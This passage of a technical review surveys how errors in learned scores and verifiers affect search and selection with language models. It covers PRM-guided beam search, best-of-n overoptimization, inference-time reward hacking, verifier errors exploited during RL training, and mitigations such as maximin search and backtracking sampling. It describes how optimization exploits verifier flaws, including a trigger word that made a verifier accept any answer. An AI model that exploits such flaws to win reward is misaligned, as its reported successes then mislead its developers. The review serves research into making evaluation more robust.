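One score was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the language model's own predictions. The search kept the solutions with the lowest perplexity. This score takes almost no extra compute because it needs no separate verifier, but fluent text can be wrong. The other score came from a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd. At width *k*, the search kept *k* paths and generated *k* continuations of each, so width four gave 16 candidates per step. Width one means a single solution with no selection.

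| Language model | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

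When perplexity guided the search, widening it made Llama 5.4 points less accurate and Mistral 3.9 points less accurate, and left Qwen unchanged. When the PRM guided it, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The standard errors are large, up to 3.7 points for a single entry, partly because they include differences between subjects. Each decline under perplexity is less than twice its combined standard error, so the contrast between perplexity and the PRM is more convincing than either decline alone.

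The researchers also traced Mistral's individual choices on high-school biology questions, where perplexity-guided search at width four scored 59.7%, against 63.0% for a single sample. In one case, the search had 12 candidates at the second step and rejected the path to the correct answer because it scored 0.009 lower than a wrong one. Across 2,770 selections, the top two candidates' scores were within 0.1 of each other 44% of the time, so small scoring errors could easily change which candidate ranked first.

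Dalal and colleagues then looked at 25 questions that the single sample got right and the wider search got wrong. The wrong solutions consistently scored higher than the right ones. This is consistent with exploitation, but a search that picks the best-scoring of many candidates will usually score higher than a single sample whether its answer is right or wrong. A stronger test would also examine the questions that the wider search corrected.

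The gains with the PRM are harder to compare with the earlier results because the baseline is one solution rather than best-of-*n*. Ranking 16 finished solutions with the same PRM might have helped just as much. The search also stopped at width four because one run on one subject at that width already took about a week on one graphics processor. The experiment shows that a better score can make a useless or harmful search helpful, but not how wide the search can become before the PRM's errors start to matter.

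### Wider beams and other training targets

Wider searches guided by a PRM have also produced clear declines in accuracy. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, ran beam search with up to 100 candidates per step and measured final-answer accuracy. They built four scores on the same 4-billion-parameter network, each trained to predict something different. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 MATH problems.

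| What the score estimates | 4 candidates | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each step is correct (PRM) | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| The value of the partial solution | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Step correctness, linked to the final outcome | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| How much the partial solution helps other models | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

The PRM's row shows overoptimization in the strict sense, with accuracy falling by almost half as the search grows. A smaller Qwen model's accuracy peaked later, rising from 66.4% with 4 candidates to 72.8% with 20, then falling to 69.2% with 100. On Chinese exam problems, its accuracy fell from 61.6% with 20 candidates to 42.3% with 100.

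These curves help explain why Dalal and colleagues found gains while Yu and colleagues found losses. Both teams, like Zhou and colleagues, used PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd labels. Dalal's team used at most 16 candidates per step and compared search with a single solution. In Yu's experiments, search also beat plain sampling when each produced one solution and search chose among eight candidates. It fell behind as the number of candidates grew to 256 and plain sampling received more attempts. The PRMs differed, so the number of candidates at which performance peaks with one does not apply to another.

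Zhou and colleagues may have made the PRM's decline worse by scoring each partial solution by its weakest step. Under this rule, another step could lower the score but never raise it, so repeating something already established was safer than attempting a difficult step that might be wrong. In the examples they show, the PRM favoured long solutions that restated their results or carried on after reaching the answer. One used 1,122 tokens to find a tangent line and stopped before giving the final equation. A few chosen examples can't show how often this happened, but they resemble the repetitive steps that Snell and colleagues saw.

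The third score in the table was trained on the same Math-Shepherd labels as the PRM, but accuracy kept rising when the search used it, so imperfect labels cannot fully explain why accuracy declined with the PRM. Even an accurate score for step correctness can guide a search badly, because a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a PRM trained on human step labels, used both to rank finished solutions and to guide search. The language model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 65.8% of the 500 MATH problems unaided. When the PRM ranked its finished solutions, accuracy averaged 76.0% over several values of *n* from 8 to 128. When the PRM guided a beam search with 16 to 48 candidates per step, accuracy was only 60% to 62%, below that of the language model alone. The ranking and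 beam search results come from separate experiments, so differences in the set-up may account for part of the gap.

Search guided by a model trained only on final outcomes reached 73% to 75%, even though that model was much worse than the PRM at finding mistakes. On a benchmark for identifying the first wrong step in a solution, it scored 37.6 and the PRM scored 56.6. The two models were also trained on different solutions, which may explain some of the difference. But a developer who chose the model that was better at detecting errors would have gotten worse search results. Gan and colleagues got their best search results, 76% to 80%, by training on both kinds of label and letting the score recover when a later step repairs an earlier mistake.

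*Value-Guided Search* (2025) uses a value model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces, to select blocks of text instead of single steps. With a budget of 64 generations and a final weighted vote, this search also outperformed both best-of-*n* and majority voting, averaging 45.7% on four sets of competition problems.

On open-ended tasks, where no answer key exists, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model to rate how promising each partial response was. Beam search improved in every setting as the number of continuations rose from 4 to 20, although with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions it still did worse than answering directly. Performance could still decline beyond 20 continuations, since the PRM-guided search with the small Qwen model was also improving at 20 candidates and declined only at 100.

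## Mathematical models of selection with an imperfect score

In experiments with learned scores, accuracy rises with more search in some set-ups and falls in others. These experiments cover only the search sizes that researchers could run. A mathematical model can cover any size and separate causes that change together in an experiment, but its conclusions depend on the kind of error it assumes. The most common assumption, independent normal noise, makes it surprisingly hard to explain why accuracy would fall.

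### One overrated step among many

Joo and Klabjan analyze a single step of a search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial solution. They call a partial solution good if some continuation of it reaches the right answer, and bad if none does. They split a learned score into the true value, a bias of limited size, and independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

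Their theorem gives a minimum for the probability that the search picks a bad candidate:

1. Add each candidate's true value and bias to get its score without noise. Let Γ be the gap between the highest such score among the good candidates and the lowest among the bad ones.
2. Pick any number λ, and place a cutoff λ above the highest noise-free score of a good candidate.
3. If every good candidate's noise stays below λ, none of them passes the cutoff. With *G* good candidates, the probability of this is at least Φ(λ/σ)^*G*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.
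4. A bad candidate starts at most Γ + λ below the cutoff, so it passes if its noise exceeds Γ + λ. With *B* bad candidates, the probability that at least one passes is at least 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^*B*.
5. If both things happen, a bad candidate has the top score. They are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

P(failure) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^*G* × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^*B*].

Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 2, λ is 0.5 and there are two good candidates. The noise on both good candidates stays below 0.5 with probability 0.69², or 48%. In that case, any bad candidate with noise above 2.5 outscores them both. Each bad candidate has a 0.62% chance of that much noise, so the chance that at least one has it is 17% among 30 bad candidates and 85% among 300. Multiplying by 48% gives a minimum failure rate of about 8% with 30 bad candidates and about 40% with 300.

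The number λ is used only in the proof. Every choice of λ gives a valid lower bound on the failure rate, and the highest bound is the most informative. The table compares that bound with the actual failure rate when every good candidate's noise-free score is exactly 2 above every bad candidate's.

| Good candidates | Bad candidates | Highest guaranteed minimum | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
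| 2 | 30 | 12.5% | 29% |
| 2 | 300 | 40% | 64% |
| 20 | 300 | 1.8% | 6% |

The first and third rows have the same proportion of good candidates, one in 16. A language model that writes ten times as many candidates would, on average, move the search from the first row to the third, and the failure rate would fall from 29% to 6%. The top score among the bad candidates rises, but so does the top score among the good ones, which start 2 points ahead. The second row describes a weaker language model, or one that produces only two distinct good candidates and keeps repeating them.

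This result does not depend on the particular numbers. If the noise is normal and equally large for all candidates, and every good candidate's noise-free score is above every bad one's, a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be good. Drawing more candidates from the same source can then only make the top-scoring one more likely to be good. Explaining a fall in accuracy like the one Zhou and colleagues measured with a PRM requires another assumption, such as a bias that puts some bad candidates above good ones.

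Joo and Klabjan's second theorem treats the number of good candidates as random. The theorem has one term for the chance that the language model writes no good candidate and another for the chance that the score picks a bad one even though a good one is available. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise finds that the loss depends on both the generator's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve. Joo and Klabjan warn that generating more candidates adds bad ones as well as good ones, but under their own assumptions the added good ones can more than make up for the bad.

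The theorem is more useful for showing that search can fail than for predicting how often it does. A larger pool may include a terrible candidate, which widens Γ and lowers the guaranteed minimum chance of failure, even though adding a bad candidate can never make the search safer. The definition of "bad" is also strict, because a partial solution must rule out the right answer completely. Few do, since a language model can often correct a mistake in a later step.

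Dalal and colleagues use a similar model with one correct candidate among *n*. Noise raises the highest wrong score by about σ√(2 log *n*), and they predict that search stops helping once this exceeds the correct candidate's lead, Δ. This puts the largest useful pool at 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), or about eight candidates when Δ is 2 and σ is 1. But with eight candidates, the correct one would still score highest about 70% of the time, compared with a 12.5% chance of picking it at random. The formula marks roughly where the highest wrong score is expected to match the correct candidate's, not where search becomes worse than no search. The model also assumes only one correct candidate in a pool of any size, which the researchers describe as the hardest case for search.

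### More steps and wider beams

The risk of losing the last good path builds up over the steps of a solution, as in the earlier ten-step example. Joo and Klabjan prove a general version, in which the probabilities of surviving each step multiply. They also assume that the noise is largest at the start, which makes the earliest choices the riskiest.

A wider beam helps because the search fails only if bad candidates fill every place in it. With two good and 300 bad candidates, keeping four paths instead of one reduces the lower bound on the failure rate from 40% to about 23%, and the actual rate from 64% to a little over a third. This protection relies on the errors being independent, since it takes four separate errors to fill the beam.

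### Four possible curves

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) rank all possible answers by learned score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. They examine how average true value varies with rank, without assuming how the errors arise. Best-of-*n* picks an answer at rank *u* with probability density *nu*^(*n*−1), which concentrates near the top as *n* grows. They prove that, as *n* increases, the expected true value of the chosen answer either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once.

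| As *n* grows, the chosen answer's true value | At the bottom of the ranking, true value | At the top of the ranking, true value |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Rises with the score | Rises with the score |
| Rises, then falls | Rises | Falls |
| Falls, then rises | Falls | Rises |
| Keeps falling | Falls | Falls |

The researchers call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but only the second row shows the rise and fall that they define as reward hacking. The theorem does not prove that learned scores must be inaccurate at the top of the ranking.

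The theorem is stated for any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose answers are correct only if their scores rank between the 50th and 70th percentiles or above the 99th. Best-of-*n* is then right 21% of the time with one answer, 26% with two, 12% with ten and 63% with 100, so the curve changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if the true value changes direction at most once from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Even then, the early rise may be missing in practice, because best-of-*n* starts at *n* = 1. If the true value peaks at the 20th percentile and then declines steadily, adding a second answer already lowers the average true value.

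Khalaf and colleagues tested the rise and fall with 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the true value equal to the learned score everywhere except at the top of the ranking, where a higher score meant a lower true value. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, a less aggressive selection rule did about 10% better than best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50. Because the researchers built in the reversal, the test shows that a faulty region this small can do damage, but not how often real verifiers have one.

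### Rare large errors, and errors on the wrong candidates

The normal distribution has thin tails, so very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. A candidate with a score of 10 then has an average true value of 5, because two fairly large numbers are more likely than one very large one. Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error above *x* falls only as 1/*x*³. A score of 10 then almost always comes from one very large error, and the average true value is only about 0.4. At a score of 100, it is about 0.04.

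*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for errors that are independent of the true value. It considers the average true value of all candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the errors have thin enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true value, it returns to the average for all candidates, so extreme selection does no better or worse than picking at random.

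To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined the scores of two reward models. One set of tests used 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and another 16,000 responses written by a language model. The scores looked thin-tailed in most tests and ambiguous in one. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found no extreme scores. However, the tests measured the scores, not the errors in them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

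Thin-tailed errors that are independent of the true value should not cause overoptimization, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the declines Gao and colleagues measured come from errors that depend on it. For example, suppose 10% of answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Among answers that score about 3, 29% are correct, but among those that score about 6, fewer than 1% are. As the search samples more answers and picks the one with the highest score, accuracy therefore rises at first and then falls toward zero, even though the errors are thin-tailed and vary independently between candidates.

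Heavy tails matter less for a verifier that outputs a probability of correctness, because neither its score nor its error can exceed 1.

### Errors that similar candidates share

In the models so far, each candidate has its own error, whereas a blind spot affects many similar candidates at once.

Selection fails differently when candidates share an error than when their errors are independent. In a simple example, good candidates are scored without error, while 300 bad ones score 2 points lower on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, at least one bad candidate outranks all the good ones 99.9% of the time, and at least four do so 91% of the time. If all 300 share a single error, there is a 2.3% chance that they all outrank the good ones, and otherwise none do. The shared error causes far fewer failures overall, but when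 it does cause one, widening the beam from one candidate to four does not help. The chance of failure is also the same with 3,000 bad candidates as with 300.

Joo and Klabjan use a second model for this kind of error, in which similar partial solutions have similar errors and each error is at most *b*. The worst-case total error is 2*b* for four completely dissimilar candidates and 4*b* for four nearly identical ones. They use this result to design a search rule that avoids keeping near-duplicates.

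Checking the same candidate again is also a poor remedy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated verifier calls on one candidate are not independent, so several approvals may all reflect the same mistake.

KataGo's misjudgement of rings is a shared error of this kind, so independent normal noise does not describe it. In Joo and Klabjan's terms, it is part of the bias, and it can make a losing move score higher than a winning one even without noise.

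Joo and Klabjan's model also leaves out two features of the Go attacks. First, an adversary steers KataGo into positions it misjudges, whereas the candidates in the model come from a generator. Second, a Go search can read far enough ahead to reach positions that the network judges correctly, which corrects the error instead of selecting for it. They argue that tree search with a language model can fail in the same way as beam search because it still favours overrated candidates. The Go results are a reason not to extend that argument to every tree search, since the attacks usually succeeded less often as KataGo searched more.

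### What verifier errors do in training

A larger body of evidence on different kinds of error comes from reinforcement learning, where a language model writes answers, a verifier marks them right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of answer marked right more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in this setting and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it again.

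Training can still work when many of the verifier's verdicts are randomly wrong. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which the review describes, a Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on 500 MATH problems even though the verdicts on 40% of the training questions were reversed. It reached 75.9% with correct verdicts. Errors are much more damaging when the model can trigger them at will. When Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept any response containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

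Some systematic errors give a model nothing to exploit. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs pass. This raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps.

Gupta and Joshi list several limits to this evidence. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Random errors can also do serious harm, since a Llama model's performance collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

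The conclusion about random errors does not carry over well to search at run time. Training averages over many verdicts, so random mistakes partly cancel and mostly slow the model's progress. Best-of-*n* picks the answer with the highest score, so a single mistake can determine the result. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which randomly reversing some of a GSM8K grader's verdicts sharply reduced best-of-32 accuracy. The sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ.

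The error rate therefore matters more at run time, especially among the highest scores. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that wrong acceptances lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the average false-positive rate. If that rate is 0.1%, the bound is one percentage point for ten attempts, but 100 points for 1,000 attempts, which is too loose to guarantee anything.

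Search and training can each exploit an error only if they find it, but training can also make the error more common. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that always earns the top score. A search over 100 responses has about a 1% chance of including it, and the next search is no more likely to do so. Training rewards the phrase whenever it appears, which can make it routine. Within a single problem, beam search is more like training. When it keeps an overrated partial solution, it writes several continuations, which may all inherit the error. The effect ends with that problem because the language model's weights do not change.

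The review also reports that the share of wrong answers rejected by one verifier, which had no access to reference answers, fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers grew stronger. No model was trained against the verifier, so this result applies directly to run-time search. A developer who measures a verifier's error rate on one language model's answers cannot assume it will stay the same after switching to a stronger model.

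## Experiments that change the search rule or replace the score

Most of the experiments described so far changed the amount of search. Others keep it roughly fixed and change either the score or the search rule, which gives more direct evidence about what causes the losses.

### True values in place of learned ones

Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Beyond the Data*, measured how much a search loses because of errors in its value network. They studied the video game Heroes of the Storm. Before each match, two teams of five take turns banning 6 of the game's 90 characters, called heroes, and picking 10. A value network trained on 1.87 million past games predicts the winner from the finished teams with 57.5% accuracy, a large edge in a balanced game. The system uses MCTS with this network to train a policy that chooses heroes, and it can search again during play.

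About 63% of the teams the policy picks include three heroes whom people had played together fewer than 25 times in the 3.73 million training teams, compared with only 5% of human teams. Segan and colleagues used 260,539 later games to test whether search favors these rare teams because the network overrates them. They found that the network was not measurably more wrong about rare teams than about common ones. Rare teams achieved about 92% of the benefit it predicted from combining particular heroes, and common teams achieved 87%. The network's main error was a form of the optimizer's curse, in which it overrated the combinations it scored highest. The top tenth of teams by this score won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted, whether they were rare or common.

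People chose all of those teams, and the network might do worse on teams that a search chooses. The researchers therefore built simulated worlds by fitting a statistical model to the same games and drawing many versions of it that were consistent with the data. In each version, every possible team has a known chance of winning, so they could run the same search with either learned or true values.

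Replacing the network's values with true values raised the search's win rate by 1.6 points on average in the main set of worlds, ranging from about 0.2 to 3.6. Across all their comparisons, the researchers report that using the network's values lowered the win rate by between almost nothing and about 6 points. But when they generated new results for every game in a world, retrained the network on them and searched again, the predicted win rate was on average 0.6 points below the true one, so the search did not systematically overstate its win rate.

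A network's errors can make a search choose a worse option even when the network doesn't overestimate that option. Suppose one team would win 58% of its games and another 55%, and the network rates them at 54% and 55%. The search picks the second team and gives up three percentage points of win rate, although the network rated that team correctly.

The results still showed some sign of overoptimization. Increasing the search during training from 200 to 800 simulations per move raised the policy's win rate, as estimated by its own value network, from 72.3% to 75.1%. The win rate estimated by separately trained judges, which shared no games with that network, did not improve, although the researchers had expected a gain of about 1.6 points.

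Restricting the policy to familiar teams did more harm than the network's errors. A rule against creating rare trios lowered performance by 2.6 points in the main worlds and by 2.7 when the researchers retrained the network. Even a search with true values lost 3.0 points under this rule, because the rule also forbids good teams. The rule would make up for this loss only if every rare team were about 4.5 points worse than the network predicts, and in the real games the difference appears to be at most about 2. Training the policy under the same rule reduced the loss to 1.1 points. The restricted system was then about as strong as the original unrestricted one.

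The search found good teams that people rarely played, so a search that moves away from its training data is not necessarily exploiting errors. But it did not move very far, since only one of its 17,200 teams contained a trio that never appeared in training. It also relied heavily on a few combinations. One trio that appeared 13 times in training was the rarest trio in 22% of its teams.

The simulated truth can also omit factors that matter in real games. The statistical model has no term for hero roles, such as healer. Real teams without a healer won only 42.4% of their games, but in the simulated worlds the policy did 1.7 points better when it could ignore role requirements. The researchers enforced those requirements in their main tests, so the results provide little evidence about errors on badly composed teams.

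### Keeping more varied candidates

Joo and Klabjan kept the language model and the PRM the same and changed only which partial solutions survive each step. Their method, maximin search, is the rule against near-duplicates that they derive from their model of shared errors. Instead of keeping the *m* highest-scoring candidates, it looks for the set of *m* candidates with the largest value of

total score − *b* × √(total similarity).

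Here *b* sets how large an error the search guards against. The total similarity is the sum of the similarities, each between 0 and 1, over all ordered pairs of candidates in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. Suppose *b* is 0.3 and the search keeps two candidates. The top two score 0.90 and 0.89 but are practically identical, and a completely different one scores 0.80. The top two have a total similarity of about 4, which gives them a value of 1.79 − 0.3√4 = 1.19. The top candidate and the different one have a total similarity of 2 and a value of 1.70 − 0.3√2 = 1.28, so the search keeps them.

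The formula gives the lowest total true value that a set could have if the errors vary smoothly between similar candidates. Finding the best set exactly would be slow, so the algorithm adds candidates one at a time and then makes swaps that improve the set. It measures similarity with the PRM's internal representation of each solution, and sets *b* from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution. With 16 candidates, this adds 0.27% to the running time.

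The researchers tested two small language models on four benchmarks with budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. The table shows accuracy on the two larger benchmarks.

| Language model and benchmark | Candidates | Best-of-*n* | Ordinary PRM search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 16 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 64 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
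| Qwen, MATH-500 | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi, GSM8K | 16 | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Phi, GSM8K | 64 | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search had the best result in 14 of the 16 settings, including four ties. Joo and Klabjan report that it improved on ordinary PRM search by 17% to 35% on average, but the accuracies they list give averages of about 3% to 28%. These are relative gains, and most of the larger ones come from two sets of only 30 competition problems each. On one of these sets, Phi's accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, a difference of little more than one problem. On MATH-500, the gains were 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

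The researchers also added independent random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary search solved about nine fewer problems and maximin search about one fewer. This is good evidence that maximin search resists random errors, although it was designed for shared errors. The researchers didn't compare it with a method that only keeps varied candidates, so part of the gain may come from variety alone.

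A theorem in the same work indicates how large a shared error the rule can handle. Suppose four bad candidates fill the beam, with similarities of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the best good candidate. If *b* is 0.3, the rule is certain to prefer some other set only when the good candidate scores within 0.3 × ¾ × (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.16, of the lowest-scoring bad one. A shared error that overrates the whole group by much more could still fill the beam with bad candidates. Even when the gap is smaller than 0.16, the theorem does not guarantee that the preferred set contains a good candidate.

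### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unfamiliar answers instead of forbidding them. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions.
2. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features for these answers.
3. For a new answer, the size of the prediction error measures how unfamiliar it is. Best-of-*n* then picks the answer with the highest learned score minus a multiple of this error.

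The table compares this rule with the learned score alone and the penalty alone. Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any *n*, followed by accuracy at *n* = 512. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the penalty network was trained only on GSM8K.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
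| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

At 512 answers, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by almost ten points. The researchers describe accuracy as rising steadily with *n*, but in these figures it falls slightly after its peak. On the two other benchmarks, the reward model was so unreliable that using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most familiar answer, worked better than including the reward model's score.

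Penalizing unfamiliar answers may help for reasons other than catching overrated reasoning. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong solution about three people's laundry first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution halved the wrong person's amount, but it also didn't put the final answer in the required format. The researchers note that the penalty favors answers in the expected format, which could account for some of the gain.

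The predictor network has to predict the features of ordinary answers well but those of unusual answers poorly. In the tests, larger predictors had about half the error of small ones but gave somewhat lower accuracy at 512 answers. A predictor trained to match a random network's features also did worse than one trained to match the reward model's features.

These results seem to contradict the team-selection study, where avoiding unfamiliar candidates hurt performance. The results probably differ because the scores misjudge different kinds of candidates. Penalizing unfamiliar candidates helps if the score mainly overrates them, but it doesn't correct errors on familiar ones, such as a high score for a wrong solution written in an ordinary style.

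### Selecting less aggressively

Soft best-of-*n* picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 1, three answers that score 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. Setting λ to zero makes all three equally likely, while a very large λ is equivalent to ordinary best-of-*n*.

Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to choose λ. It needs a sample of answers with both learned scores and true values. The true values could come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for regular use. The algorithm replaces the learned scores with their ranks, then looks for the λ at which higher-ranked answers, among those the rule would select, are no longer better on average. Selecting harder than this would lower the true value. The same approach can choose *n* for ordinary best-of-*n*.

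After the test with a fault built into the top scores, the researchers ran another that followed Gao and colleagues in treating a larger reward model's scores as the truth. Their proxy models had 44 million parameters, and in some runs 25% of the labels were noisy. They had 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. When best-of-*n* improved and then declined, soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen λ reached the peak without the later decline. When the learned score was misleading from the start, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

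Tuning sets one level of selection for many problems, so it can miss errors in the score that affect few of them. If an error affects one problem in 100, a random sample of 100 problems has a 37% chance of including no affected problems. If the sample does include some, reducing λ protects those problems but makes less use of the score on all the others, where it may be accurate.

Beam search can also rely less on its verifier by keeping more candidates. Yu and colleagues tested this on the first step of a solution and found that keeping more candidates brought the verifier closer to a perfect judge, which always keeps a valid step if there is one. A significant gap remained even when the search kept 16 candidates. They also tried two simple ways to reduce the search's reliance on the verifier. Both helped, but the researchers describe these tests as preliminary.

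### Sampling with backtracking

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces VGB, an algorithm that samples answers instead of trying to find the highest-scoring one. It aims to produce each answer with a probability proportional to the language model's probability for it multiplied by a reward. If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, VGB should produce only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the language model would.

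The value of a partial answer is the average reward of the language model's continuations. A simple method samples each token (a word or part of a word) with probability proportional to the language model's probability for that token times the value of the extended text. This gives the desired mixture of answers if the values are exact, but small errors in them can compound.

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where any string containing *c* gets no reward. The letters *a* and *b* should be equally common. Suppose the value network overrates every partial string ending in *a* by 10%. The simple method then writes *a* about 52.4% of the time. Although no single estimate is off by more than 10%, 10,000 letters would include about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many.

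VGB can also erase what it has written. From its current partial answer, it chooses at random between two kinds of move:

- It can add a token, with a weight equal to the language model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the extended text.
- It can erase the last token, with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current text.

If the network overrates a partial answer, VGB is more likely to write it but also more likely to erase it, and the two effects cancel out. After enough moves, finished answers appear in the right proportions even when the values of partial answers are wrong, as long as VGB has the true reward for each finished answer.

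Backtracking also helps when value estimates are delayed. In another example, the value network always returns the value from one token earlier, so the simple method has no guidance about which token to choose next. VGB can still erase a bad token on the next move, once the estimate reflects it.

Rohatgi and colleagues' main guarantee is that VGB's accuracy does not get worse as answers get longer, provided every estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value. They also prove results for errors that are small only on average. The disadvantage is extra computation: when the values are accurate, VGB erases tokens about as often as it adds them, so it needs roughly 10,000 moves to write 100 tokens.

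VGB used trained value networks on tasks such as completing sequences of matching brackets and writing test cases for Python programs. It came closer to the desired mixture of answers than simpler sampling methods did on a range of measures. It also produced more coherent text than the standard method when the text had to satisfy a fixed constraint, though that experiment didn't use a trained value network. These results support the claim that backtracking limits the build-up of errors, but none of the experiments involved solving mathematics problems.

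The main guarantee doesn't cover severe blind spots, such as when KataGo passed too early and its value head overestimated its chance of winning by a factor of more than 80. The assumption also requires the network to assign a value of zero to every partial answer that has no chance of success, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

### Errors that every judge shares

A separate experiment by Segan and colleagues comes closest to testing a systematic error. Their value network takes in statistics about past games, such as how often particular pairs of heroes win. In a deliberately flawed version, the statistics for each training game included that game's own result. The network learned to give these statistics too much weight, and its predictions for new games were overconfident.

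The researchers trained the value networks on half of their data and independent judges on the other half, then increased the search from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations.

| Value network | Win rate according to the value network | Win rate according to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statistics | 68.0% to 74.0% | 66.0% to 72.1% |
| Flawed statistics | 75.4% to 83.4% | 64.4% to 67.1% |

The judges confirmed almost the entire gain when the statistics were correct, but only about a third of it when they were flawed. When a flawed network had an eighth as much training data, its own estimate rose to 94.1%, but the judges measured no improvement beyond 4,096 simulations.

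The error did more damage when the researchers used the flawed network to train a policy. Raising search during training from 200 to 800 simulations per move lowered the judged win rate from 68.6% to 60.7%, and the share of teams with missing or badly duplicated roles rose from 27% to 75%. With correct statistics, the same increase in search raised the judged win rate by 1.6 points. The judges are learned models too, but two indices built from the results of real games also fell by about 3 points with the flawed network. This is clear evidence that more search can exploit a systematic error, and that correcting the score can prevent this.

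Changing the search rule helped much less. The researchers trained four networks on the same flawed statistics and lowered a team's score when the networks disagreed about it. Because all four had learned the same mistake, they rarely disagreed. The judged win rate rose by at most 1.2 points, to 65.1%, while a group of networks trained on correct statistics reached 66.1%.

Flawed statistics affect the whole score, whereas a blind spot like KataGo's affects one class of positions. No controlled experiment has tested maximin search or the familiarity penalty on the second kind of error, and none of these studies trained an opponent against the new rule. Generating more answers tests a rule to some extent, because the system then uses the new score to pick from a larger set, but this is a much weaker test than training new attackers against each repaired version of KataGo. A comparable test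 of the familiarity penalty would train a language model to write wrong solutions in an ordinary style. For maximin search, the attacker would need to produce overrated partial solutions that look different from one another.

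## Learned scores in the search for molecules, proteins and mathematical constructions

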